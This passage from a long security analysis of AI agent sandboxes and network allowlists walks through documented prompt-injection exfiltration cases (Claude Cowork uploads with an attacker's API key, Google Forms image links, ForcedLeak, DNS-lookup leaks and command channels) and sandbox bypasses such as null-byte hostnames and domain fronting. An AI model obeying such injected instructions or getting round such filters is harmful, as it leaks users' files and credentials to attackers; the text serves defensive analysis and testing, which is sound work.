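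A company that needs a fixed version of a remote tool has to run the server itself, which is possible only if the operator publishes the code. Even then, the server for an email tool has to pass messages to the mail provider, whose software can change without notice. Pinning reduces the number of parties the user has to trust, but anyone using a connected service still has to trust its provider.

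### The cost of holding back updates

A pin blocks security fixes along with malicious updates until someone reviews the next release. If attackers are already using a flaw in the pinned version, the pin keeps the user exposed. A team with dozens of tools may fall behind on reviews and keep running outdated versions.

Many of the benefits of pinning come from waiting while other people discover the problem. Socket reported the malicious MemTensor packages within seven hours of the first one, so waiting a day before installing updates would probably have been enough. The malicious line in postmark-mcp went unnoticed for about a week. A two-week delay would have covered both cases, but it would also have left known flaws unpatched for two weeks.

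Teams can shorten the delay for urgent security fixes, but these releases still need a quick review because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. Waiting also fails against an attacker who targets one company or stays inactive for months, since there may be no earlier victim to report the attack.

### Plugin4Shell and unchecked pins

A pin protects the user only if the software enforces it. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not verify that the plugin they installed was the one the marketplace had pinned. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

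Plugin marketplaces often keep a plugin's code in a repository managed with Git, a program that tracks versions of files. The marketplace pins the plugin by listing the hash of one commit, which is an exact snapshot of the repository. The agents requested that commit from Git but didn't check what they received. Git also accepts branch names in these requests, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could create a branch name that Git confused with the pinned commit. The agent would then install different code and report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit, but a similar confusion over names could make it install different code.

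The fix takes about one line of code. After Git finishes, the agent checks which commit is on the disk and stops if it doesn't match the pin.

To use the flaw, an attacker had to control the plugin's repository. The attacker could be the plugin's author or someone who had stolen a maintainer's account or taken over the repository as in SkillJacking. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest and its reviewers were careful, and the marketplace could do little to prevent it. AIR notes that a marketplace could block the main form of the attack by accepting only hosts that forbid such confusing names, which in practice means GitHub, but this would exclude other hosts that the agents support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

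AIR calls the attack "zero-click", which presumably applies when an agent installs or refreshes plugins automatically. Its figure of millions of vulnerable agents appears to be based on how many people use the four products, not how many were attacked. AIR sells its own marketplace, but the flaw is real, and OpenAI's public Codex changelog includes a fix for it.

The technology blog Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September 2026. At that point, the fixes stood as follows:

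| Agent | Fix | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released in June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The list of changes includes verification of plugin commits, and AIR checked the fix in August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | The blog found no relevant entry in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR that it was retiring the product |

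Anthropic's release notes for that update did not mention pins, so an administrator who used the notes to decide which updates to prioritize might not have treated it as urgent. Meanwhile, GitHub's documentation for Copilot's command-line tool still described pinned plugins as unaffected by changes in branches. People who use Copilot or Gemini CLI should not rely on a plugin pin unless they have checked the installed commit or can confirm a later fix.

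The fixes do not close the tool update gap, because even correctly enforced pins protect only the tools that somebody has pinned. Kan and colleagues ran ETUDE on Claude Code 2.1.284 and Codex CLI 0.159.3, both newer than the repaired versions.

### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

npm made a related mistake when it decided who could publish a package. The attacker in the MemTensor case had stolen publish tokens, and npm's Trusted Publishing feature, generally available since July 2025, removes the need for long-lived tokens of that kind. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish the package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a credential that expires within minutes, as Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains.

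Bloom Security found that npm identified the repository by name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes register the old name, add a workflow with the right filename, and publish new versions of the package without stealing anything. The identity token also contained the permanent number GitHub gives every repository, but npm didn't check it. Bloom researcher Golan Myers compared this to "a lock that checks the address on the door", in a disclosure quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

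According to The Hacker News, npm ignored the permanent number only until the first successful release from the linked repository. The flaw therefore exposed only packages whose maintainers had set up Trusted Publishing for a repository, never used it to publish from there, and then given up the repository's name. This could easily happen, because npm lets each package have up to ten trusted publishers at once and maintainers may forget an unused one.

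Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together get over a million downloads a month. That is several hundred downloads per package on average, many of them probably by automated systems. Bloom demonstrated the whole attack on its own package. Myers told Zorz that nobody knows whether anyone has used it against real packages.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026. GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later but did not announce a fix until 2 October. A new Trusted Publishing configuration now expires unless the maintainer publishes with it within 48 hours. The first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent ID, so a later owner of the same name cannot use it. Zorz notes that GitHub has not said whether this also covers configurations that published before the change. Bloom's disclosure indicates that npm already checked the permanent ID after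 a first release. If so, those configurations were already protected.

A hijacked release would also have had valid provenance. Its build record would have listed the attacker's repository under the old name that the maintainer had once registered, so a user who compared names would have found the one they expected. A project that pinned its packages would not have installed the hijacked release until someone updated the pin.

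## How an approved domain can carry data to an attacker

If a malicious tool gets past the scanners and the pins, a domain allowlist may still stop it from sending data to the attacker's own server. The attacker can avoid this by having the tool send the data to their account on an approved host. A filter that works as designed can still let the data out, because it checks the host but not whose account receives the data.

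### Who can read what a program writes

The failure can be described precisely with some notation, which is not standard in the field. Let L be the list of approved hosts. For each host d on L, let W(d) be everyone who can read something that a program writes through d. Writing includes anything that leaves data behind, such as uploading a file, publishing a package or submitting a form. W(d) includes everyone who can read what the program writes from any account it could use, including one whose key the attacker supplies.

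A list can prevent leaks only if, for every d on L, W(d) contains only people and organisations that the user trusts with the data, so one bad host is enough to break this condition. The reputation of the company behind a host is weak evidence of who is in W(d), because a reputable company can run a service on which anyone can publish.

All three hosts on the developer's list fail:

| Approved host | Who is in W(d) |
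|---|---|
| Model provider | Any customer of the provider whose key the program uses |
| Package registry | Everyone, because anyone can download a public package |
| Code host | Everyone, because anyone can read a public repository |

The developer's cloud key is short enough to fit in any of these places. A program needs an account to write to the registry or the code host. It might find the developer's own login on the laptop, or the attacker could supply one, since accounts are free. With the model provider, the attacker has to supply the account, because anything in the developer's account stays private.

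### The Claude Files API

In *Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through a model provider's host. Claude's code-running feature had recently gained network access, and its default setting, "Package managers only", allowed a short list of hosts. The first on the list was api.anthropic.com, through which programs use Anthropic's services. A program with a customer's key can query Claude there, and it can also use the Files API to upload files of up to 30 MB to that customer's account.

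In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains an attacker's instructions. Claude saves the user's last conversation to a file, then runs code that uploads the file. The code uses the attacker's key, which is in the instructions, so the file goes to the attacker's account.

Rehberger reported this to Anthropic on 25 October. The company closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. By 30 October, it had confirmed that such reports were in scope and that closing this one was a mistake. Its documentation advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Rehberger suggested fixing the problem by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

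The route was still open when Anthropic released Claude Cowork in January 2026. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated this attack:

1. The user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files.
2. The user uploads a document from the internet that poses as a skill for real estate work. It contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key.
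3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the files with the skill.
4. Claude follows the instructions and runs a command that uploads the largest file to the attacker's account.
5. The filter finds api.anthropic.com on its list and lets the upload through.

Cowork never asked for approval. The stolen loan estimate contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but PromptArmor got Opus 4.5 to upload customer records in a separate test. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either model. On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

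In May 2026 Anthropic published its own account of the attack, which confirmed how it worked. Cowork needs access to api.anthropic.com, but approving that domain also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company wrote. It had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and now suggests thinking of it as a "capability grant", meaning that approving a host gives the agent every function available through that host.

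Two of Anthropic's other conclusions are less convincing. The company writes that defences in the model could not have helped because there was nothing unusual for them to catch. But Embrace The Red reports that after the first success, Claude refused the instructions for some time, especially when they included a key in plain text. These refusals were a weak defence, since Rehberger eventually found a version that worked, but they made the attack harder. Anthropic also treats the case as a warning about custom software, because it sees its own allowlist proxy as the part that failed. But the proxy enforced its rule correctly, and a better-tested proxy with the same rule would also have let the files out.

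### Tying a request to the user's account

Anthropic's fix closely resembles Rehberger's suggestion. A new proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a request with the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address, presumably because Cowork's allowlist does not restrict what those servers can fetch. The fix shrinks W(api.anthropic.com) from every Anthropic customer to the user and Anthropic.

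Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from other customers' requests. However, Anthropic says that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine, and a proxy that runs inside it is presumably not one of them.

Companies can also tell Anthropic's server which organisations their staff may use. With a feature called tenant restrictions, a company's network proxy adds this list to each request in a header. Anthropic then refuses requests from any other organisation's account, including those made with an API key, so the upload with the attacker's key would fail. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to add the header, and all traffic has to pass through the proxy because Anthropic does not restrict requests without the header. OpenAI offers a similar control for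 ChatGPT workspaces, which also requires the company to decrypt its traffic.

The web version of Claude Code has a more specific check for code hosts. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the sandbox holds only a limited credential, and a proxy outside it handles all communication with GitHub. Before attaching the real access token, the proxy verifies the credential and the content of the request, for example that the agent is sending code only to the branch the user configured. Checking only that a request uses the developer's account wouldn't be enough, because a program with the developer's GitHub login could put the cloud key in a new public repository, where anyone could read it. Even the branch check protects the key only if the configured repository is private.

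### Public uploads, forms and shared hosting

In its review of commonly approved domains, PromptArmor warns that injected instructions could make an agent publish data in an npm package or a public GitHub repository. An attacker can also use GitHub to post new instructions for an agent that is already compromised. Docker gives a similar warning about GitHub in its documentation for agent sandboxes, as does Anthropic, which adds that users are responsible for allowing only trusted domains. This advice is hard to follow because most developers trust GitHub, but they would also need to consider whether they trust everyone who can read what an agent posts there.

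Many companies approve docs.google.com so that an agent can read shared documents, but that host also serves Google Forms. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* shows how this exposed users of Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant. Superhuman's content security policy, a list of hosts from which a browser may load resources such as images, included docs.google.com.

The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the user asks for a summary of recent mail, the assistant reads that email along with the others. It then writes a reply containing an image whose address is a link to the attacker's form, already filled in with text from the other emails. When the browser tries to load the image, it submits the form. The user doesn't have to click anything or even open the malicious email. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several emails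 this way and, in another test, parts of more than 40 emails from a single reply.

Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on the first working day after the report. A few months later, PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* described the same route in OpenAI's Codex, and OpenAI has fixed it too. A rule that allowed only GET requests would not have stopped the data, because browsers use GET requests to load images. Such a rule would work only if GET requests could not store data on the site, but a GET request to Google Forms can submit an answer.

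Administrators can make W(d) much larger by approving a pattern instead of one host. A developer whose agent needs one storage folder on Amazon's cloud might approve every address ending in amazonaws.com. PromptArmor points out that any Amazon customer, including an attacker, can create a matching address. The same applies to broad patterns for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Administrators can avoid this by approving only the exact address the agent needs.

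### A trusted domain for five dollars

W(d) can also change while the allowlist stays the same. In 2025 Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found an example in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building sales and customer service agents. Noma called the attack ForcedLeak.

SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that companies can use Salesforce to put a contact form on their website and save the answers in their customer database. An attacker could enter instructions for the agent in this form. When an employee later asked the agent about the entry, the agent would collect email addresses from the database and put them in an image URL, much as in the Superhuman attack.

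Salesforce had a content security policy to block images from untrusted hosts, but the policy still approved every host under my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired (Willison, 2025). Anyone could have registered the domain and joined W(d) without changing the allowlist. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* puts the price at $5. Noma's researchers registered the domain, and the data in their test arrived at their own server.

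Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents on 8 September, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce also recovered the domain (The Hacker News, 2025). The new list should stop agents from sending data to unapproved addresses, but it is another allowlist, so someone has to remove each domain before its registration lapses.

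An attacker can sometimes take over part of a domain that its owner still holds. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, found that an allowlist blocked every transfer to a clearly external domain, but it warns that attackers could use hacked legitimate sites, subdomain takeovers or open redirects. In a subdomain takeover, a company gives up a hosting account but leaves a subdomain pointing to it, and an attacker claims the account. An open redirect is a page on a trusted site that forwards visitors to any address named in the link. An open redirect could get past a check on the first link alone, but a proxy that checks every connection should still block the one to the attacker's domain.

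PromptArmor suggests evaluating a domain before approving it by asking whether users can create their own addresses under it, whether it accepts data sent with a key that an attacker could supply, whether it contains places an attacker could control, such as a form, and who controls the domain itself. These questions are a practical way to estimate W(d). Salesforce's expired domain shows that administrators need to keep checking who controls a domain after they approve it.

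### Testing the rule on postmark-mcp

The postmark-mcp server added a hidden recipient to the user's emails. Suppose a domain allowlist had covered the server and the user had approved only Postmark's host. Postmark delivers to any valid address, so W(d) contains everyone with an email account, and the list fails the condition even without malicious code.

According to Postmark's *Email API*, a program sends an email by making a request to api.postmarkapp.com with the user's token in a header. The body of the request lists up to 50 recipients in total, in fields for direct, copied and blind-copied addresses. An attacker can steal a copy of the email by adding one address to the blind-copy field, which changes the traffic very little.

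| Check on the outgoing request | Result for an email with the hidden recipient |
|---|---|
| Is the host on the list? | Passes, because Postmark is approved |
| Is this a normal function of the service? | Passes, because the tool is supposed to send email |
| Does the token belong to the user? | Passes, because the server uses the user's own token |
| Did the user approve every recipient? | Fails |

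The third result means a check like the one Anthropic added to Cowork would not have stopped this theft. In the Cowork attack, the request differed from a legitimate one because it used the attacker's key, whereas postmark-mcp sent everything from the victim's account. In its deployment guide, Anthropic tells developers to make sure an agent cannot use its credentials for an approved domain to send data out. For email, a filter would have to decrypt the request, read all three recipient fields and compare them with the addresses the user had approved.

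### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied this kind of leak for more than 50 years. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs another person's program, called a service, on confidential data. Even if the service can read only the data it needs, it can do its job badly, which leaves wrong results as evidence, or pass the data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. The developer in the example faces this problem with the text-cleaning tool.

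In one leak on Lampson's list, which closely resembles the Files API attack, the service writes the data to a file in its owner's directory, and the owner collects it later. In another, the service can encode data in its bill, which the owner has to see. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because the service has a proper reason to use it. The recipient fields of an email are also a legitimate channel, and they can hold far more data than a bill.

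The simplest solution would be to forbid the service from calling any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical. A coding agent under such a rule could not download a library. Lampson therefore proposed a rule called transitivity, under which a confined program may call another program only if that program is also confined or is trusted. A program is trusted if the customer believes that it will not leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

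The company behind an approved domain can often be trusted not to steal data, but its service can still be used to leak it. A developer may reasonably believe that GitHub will not steal the company's keys, but GitHub will publish whatever an account holder uploads, so a malicious tool can use it to leak them.

Transitivity also explains a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork that Willison (2026) describes. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and the inbox displayed images from outside websites. When the user opened a message, loading its images could send data to an attacker, including download links for the user's files stored in OneDrive. W(d) for the inbox therefore included the owners of those websites, even though the user was the only recipient of the email.

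For legitimate channels, Lampson proposed a rule called masking, under which the customer decides everything the service puts into the channel. Applied to postmark-mcp, the user or the host application would set every recipient, and the tool could not add one. Lampson also described covert channels, which are not designed to carry information. For example, a service could send a slow signal by varying how heavily it loads the computer. Blocking these channels completely may require too many resources, so Lampson suggested limiting how much data they can carry.

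### Hardy's confused deputy

The second idea explains why a permission granted for one purpose can serve another. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging information. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, it overwrote the billing records.

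The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that had given it access to the directory. It had no way to specify which authority it was using for each file, so Hardy called it a confused deputy. Claude was in a similar position in the Cowork attack. It read the loan estimate with the user's permission and uploaded it with the attacker's key, and the filter didn't check the permission or the key.

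An allowlist entry resembles the compiler's permission to write to its directory. Tymshare granted that permission so the compiler could write the statistics file, but it also covered the billing file. Anthropic approved api.anthropic.com so that Cowork could use Claude, but the approval also allowed uploads to strangers' accounts. Hardy notes that the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the company added the permission. An administrator can likewise make a previously safe agent unsafe by adding a host to its allowlist.

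Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are single references that both identify something and give permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and access control systems are fundamentally different.

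In the phrase "capability grant," Anthropic uses "capability" more loosely than Hardy did. Allowlisting a domain permits every function at that host without specifying an account, whereas Hardy wanted each permission to identify exactly what it was for. The fix for Cowork comes closer to Hardy's design, because requests from the virtual machine to Anthropic's API can now reach only the user's account.

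A narrower capability gives more protection. One that let postmark-mcp send any email from the user's account would have allowed the theft, but one limited to sending one message to one recipient would have prevented it.

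## Traffic that network filters misread or never see

An allowlist can contain only safe hosts and still let data out if the software that enforces it misreads a rule, misreads a request, or never sees the traffic. Most of the well-documented cases involve Anthropic's products. This may be as much because Anthropic publishes the source code of Claude Code's sandbox, which lets outside researchers study it, as because of the quality of the products.

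### An empty list that allowed everything

Claude Code's sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. If a user gave it an empty list of approved domains, sandboxed commands could connect to any host on the internet, although Anthropic's documentation said an empty list would block all network access.

The sandbox used its egress proxy only if the list of approved domains had at least one entry. An empty list correctly left the proxy off, but the same check controlled whether the sandbox blocked direct connections, so an empty list also left those unblocked. Anthropic fixed this by separating the two checks.

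The official advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-9gqj-5w7c-vx47* (2025), credits the user bendrucker with reporting the bug. Security researcher Aonan Guan reported it independently a few days later and showed that Claude Code could send data to outside servers. Anthropic released the fix in Claude Code 2.0.55 on 26 November, so users with an empty list were exposed for up to 37 days.

The bug is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-66479. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of 1.8 out of 10, which Guan thinks is too low. The bug affected only people who had chosen the strictest setting, but it removed all their network protection.

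The entry names sandbox-runtime, the library that contained the bug, not Claude Code. According to *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026), Guan asked for a separate entry for Claude Code, and Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library." Most Claude Code users have probably never heard of the library, so few would have recognised the warning.

Empty and unset allowlists can have different effects. Anthropic's *Web tools* explains the rules for companies that run Claude Desktop with a model from another provider, such as Amazon's cloud. In the app's coding sessions, an empty list stops sandboxed commands from reaching any host. An unset list does the same if the company delivers its settings through a device-management system. If the settings come only from a file on the computer, an unset list does not by itself turn on the sandbox, and commands may reach any host the network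 allows. Anthropic chose this behaviour deliberately, but an administrator who leaves the field blank could easily expect something else.

### One hostname, two readings

Guan's second finding concerned allowlists with wildcard entries, such as one that approves every subdomain of google.com. The filter applied these entries by checking whether the requested hostname ended in the approved domain. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes how a program could defeat this check with a hostname containing a null character, which much software treats as the end of a piece of text. The filter checked the whole name, found the approved ending and allowed the connection. The operating system read only the part before the null character and connected to that host, which could belong to an attacker.

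An attack could work only if the allowlist contained a wildcard, the sandbox could read something worth stealing, and the attacker could run code inside the sandbox, perhaps through a malicious package or injected instructions. Exact entries should have been safe because the malformed name would not have matched them, so the developer in the example would have avoided this flaw by listing all three hosts by their full names.

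Guan and Anthropic gave different dates for the fix. Guan said the flaw lasted from the sandbox's release until version 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had published the corrected code on 27 March and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, before Guan reported the flaw on 3 April. Guan later told Lyons that he did not dispute this timeline, so the fix probably shipped in 2.1.88. Under both accounts, the flaw lasted more than five months and 2.1.90 is a safe minimum version.

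Anthropic closed Guan's report as a duplicate of its own finding. It did not issue a CVE entry or mention the flaw in its release notes, and a spokesperson told Lyons that "anyone can view" the published code change. A published code change is a poor substitute for a warning, because attackers have a reason to search code changes for recently fixed flaws, while most users read the release notes at most.

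Despite the hostname flaw, the sandbox still blocked ordinary connections to unapproved hosts. Guan's argument that "Shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one", because users believe they have protection, is therefore too strong for this flaw. But some users did rely on the flawed sandbox in place of approval prompts, since Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without asking for approval in one of the sandbox's two modes.

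Guan advises anyone who used a wildcard on a machine with credentials to treat the whole period as a possible leak. Neither SecurityWeek nor Lyons reports a real attack that used either flaw.

These two bugs are better evidence for Anthropic's warning about custom software than the Cowork upload attack was. In both cases, the operating system's isolation worked as designed, but Anthropic's own code gave it the wrong instructions or passed it the wrong name.

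### Encrypted requests and domain fronting

A filter can also read a hostname correctly and still let a request through to a different site. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that a program may be able to use domain fronting to get past Claude Code's proxy, because the proxy does not decrypt traffic by default. Domain fronting relies on content delivery networks, companies that host copies of many websites on shared servers. The program names an approved site when it opens the connection, then names a different site on the same network inside the encrypted request, which the filter can't read without decrypting it.

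Blocking this requires a proxy that decrypts each request and checks the inner name too. Anthropic lets companies supply their own proxy, but programs in the sandbox then have to trust its certificate.

### Preventing and testing for misreadings

A filter can prevent the null-character problem by rejecting any hostname that contains invalid characters. It should then use the same cleaned-up name to check the allowlist and to open the connection, because two pieces of software that each interpret the original text may disagree.

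An operator can test the basic rules without special skill. With an empty list, every connection should fail. After the operator approves one harmless host, connections to that host should work and all others should still fail. This test would have exposed the empty-list bug in minutes.

The agent has to run the sandbox test itself because, as Anthropic notes, commands a person types at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. If the agent offers to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, the operator should decline.

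Operators should also run the test on each type of machine. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a component the sandbox needs is missing. It also runs them without a sandbox on Windows, unless the user runs Claude Code inside the Linux environment that Windows provides. Administrators can have Claude Code exit instead when the sandbox cannot start.

Few operators will test malformed hostnames, and the vendor is better placed to include them in its automated tests. Operators can protect themselves by installing updates and avoiding wildcards.

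### Data in a name lookup

Before a program can connect to a host, it has to look up the host's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). Servers forward the query until it reaches one that the domain's owner has chosen. The owner can record the full name in the query, including any text in front of the domain. A program can therefore send data to the owner by putting it in that text and looking up the name, even if it never opens a connection to the host.

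A hostname holds only about 250 characters, so stealing a large file through DNS lookups is slow, but a developer's cloud key would fit in a single lookup.

Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* describes this leak in the sandbox where Claude runs code. The proxy correctly blocked web requests, but the sandbox looked up each name before the proxy made its decision. The demonstration used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the default settings:

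1. The user has connected Google Drive and asks Claude to summarise a document that poses as a policy on using AI.
2. Instructions in the document present the leak as a test of the sandbox's security.
3. Claude copies an earlier message from the chat into a file, because the sandbox has no direct access to the conversation.
4. Claude runs a command that tries to contact a host whose name includes the message.
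5. The proxy refuses the web request, but the lookup has already reached the researcher's server.

The command ended with an access-forbidden error, so anyone who read the output would have concluded that the sandbox had stopped the leak.

Zenity Labs reported the problem on 28 November 2025 and found the channel closed when it retested on 12 December. When the researcher tried again a few months later, the leak was back because a newer deployment had undone the fix.

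This time the researcher used the channel in both directions. Answers to lookups can carry text, so an attacker's server can reply with a command. The researcher gave Claude a data file in a format that can run code when a program loads it, and Claude loaded the file to inspect it. The code then fetched commands through lookups and returned their results the same way. Claude could not reply to the user while the code ran, so an unusually long wait was one of the few visible signs.

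Anthropic closed the second report, dated 29 May 2026, as a duplicate because another researcher had already reported that lookups were getting out again. Anthropic argued, correctly, that blocking the outgoing lookups would also stop the answers. Zenity Labs does not report a second fix.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* states that all traffic leaving a Cowork cloud session passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot bypass. If "all traffic" includes name lookups, that channel is closed in those sessions, but the article does not mention lookups. It also does not cover the sandbox for ordinary chats.

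The fix is to stop the sandbox from looking up hostnames itself. Programs can instead pass each hostname to the proxy, which looks it up only if it is on the allowlist. The sandbox also has to block direct contact with outside DNS servers, or a program could send its queries to them.

An operator can test for this using a domain whose DNS server logs they can read. They ask the agent to contact a made-up, harmless name under that domain, then check the logs. If the name appears, DNS lookups are getting out, even if the agent received an error. Operators should repeat the test after updates, because Anthropic's first fix did not last.

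### Web search and the browser in Claude Cowork

A network filter has no effect on a component that runs somewhere else. The security company Pluto Security found three layers of network control around Claude Cowork's virtual machine: limits on what programs can ask the operating system to do, a proxy that inspects traffic, and a filter on the host computer. Web search bypasses all three. Anthropic documents this exception, but Pluto Security warns that administrators can easily miss it.

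An agent's search query can contain private data, but it goes to the search service, where an attacker usually cannot read it. Search results can also bring an attacker's instructions to the agent, even when network access is turned off. An administrator who turns it off may wrongly believe that the agent can no longer read text from strangers. Pluto Security advises companies to turn off search unless an approved task needs it.

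It considers the browser a greater risk. Claude's Chrome extension also works outside the virtual machine, in the user's own browser, where the user may be logged in to email or payroll. Claude could then follow instructions injected into a web page while it has access to those accounts.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* listed only web search as an exception. By late November, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* also listed web fetch, which retrieves individual pages, and MCP servers, including the Chrome extension. A separate limit lets Claude fetch only search results and addresses that the user has shared, which makes it harder for injected instructions to get Claude to open an invented address containing private data.

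The architecture overview, by contrast, describes a permission system that applies the organisation's network settings to local sessions, including web fetches and local MCP servers. The two descriptions may be compatible if the permission system checks the agent's calls to a server but not the connections that the server's own code opens. Administrators would be safer assuming that the less protective description is correct.

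### Local MCP servers outside the virtual machine

Cowork originally ran local MCP servers inside its virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out partly because some needed to reach databases and other local programs. The servers were also harder to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to the machine could break the software they depended on. The move also matched Claude Desktop, where Anthropic treats a local server like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow.

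The auditing argument has some merit, because a company's security software usually cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine but can monitor a server that runs directly on the computer.

But the move removes the main obstacle for a trojaned server. Suppose the developer adds the text-cleaning tool to Cowork and shares only a folder of reports. The virtual machine confines the code that Claude writes, but the text-cleaning server runs outside it with the developer's permissions. The server can read the cloud key in a folder the developer never shared and send it straight to the attacker. It does not need an approved domain, a malformed hostname or a name lookup, because its connection does not pass through the filter.

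Anthropic's comparison with other installed software is accurate, but the comparison fits poorly with the company's reasons for building the virtual machine. Anthropic wrote that a non-technical office worker should not have to judge shell commands. Judging whether an unfamiliar MCP server is safe is at least as hard, and people with individual accounts have no administrator to do it for them.

Pluto Security recommends local servers over remote ones because the user controls the process and a remote operator could return malicious text. That advice makes sense for a server whose code someone has reviewed and pinned, but an unreviewed server from a marketplace can be riskier to run locally because it can also search the user's computer.

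### Changes to Cowork since July 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* described an agent that ran on the user's device. By October, the agent and its code ran on Anthropic's servers by default, except in Enterprise organisations, which have to turn this on. On the individual Pro and Max plans, local sessions remain only for tasks that users started on the device before 6 October.

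The cloud version improves on the old one by enforcing the network rules outside the sandbox, so an agent that gained full control of its sandbox should still be unable to change them. The access tokens for connected services also stay outside the sandbox.

Local MCP servers benefit much less because they run on the user's computer, outside the cloud sandbox and its proxy. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, a cloud session can use them through the desktop app while the app is open. The trojaned text-cleaner could therefore steal the key just as before.

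### The same gap in other products

GitHub describes a similar limit in the firewall for its Copilot cloud agent, which does not apply to traffic from MCP servers. GitHub warns customers not to treat the firewall as a complete security solution. When the firewall blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request, but MCP server traffic produces no such warning.

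| Product | What the host list covers | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start | Local MCP servers, hooks, built-in web tools |
| Claude Cowork | Code in the virtual machine or cloud sandbox | Web search, web fetch, MCP servers, the Chrome extension |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Processes the agent starts through its shell tool | MCP servers, setup steps |

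A plugin's author can also approve hosts that are not on the administrator's allowlist. In the version of Claude Desktop that uses another provider's model, a plugin can add a command-line tool to the Cowork sandbox and declare which hosts that tool needs. Anthropic states that the tool can reach those hosts "whatever the list holds".

### Bringing outside components under the filter

The most complete fix is still to run the agent and all its local servers inside one filtered container or virtual machine. If that breaks too much, a user can sandbox a single server, for which Anthropic suggests its sandbox-runtime library. The text-cleaning server needs no network access, so its list of approved domains should be empty, provided the library is version 0.0.16 or later, which fixes the empty-list bug.

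In Cowork, administrators can disable local MCP servers and desktop extensions on the devices they manage. They can also turn off web search and the Chrome extension for the whole organisation. With local servers disabled, a cloud session can use only the desktop app's file tools, which are limited to folders the user has connected. Changes to the network settings apply only to new sessions, so a test in an open session may reflect the old settings.

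Operators have to test each component separately, since a blocked shell command doesn't show that an MCP server's traffic is blocked too. They can install a harmless MCP server that tries to contact an unapproved host they control, then check that host's log for the connection. Hooks and setup scripts need the same test. Search and fetching may run on the provider's computers. To check, operators can turn off network access and see whether the agent can still find and open a public page.

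## What network filters can stop

A domain allowlist can still prevent many data thefts if it covers the process that sends the data. Such an allowlist would have stopped the MemTensor malware from sending keys to the attacker's own domain, and rewording an injected instruction does not change which domains it blocks.

### Allowlists against injected instructions

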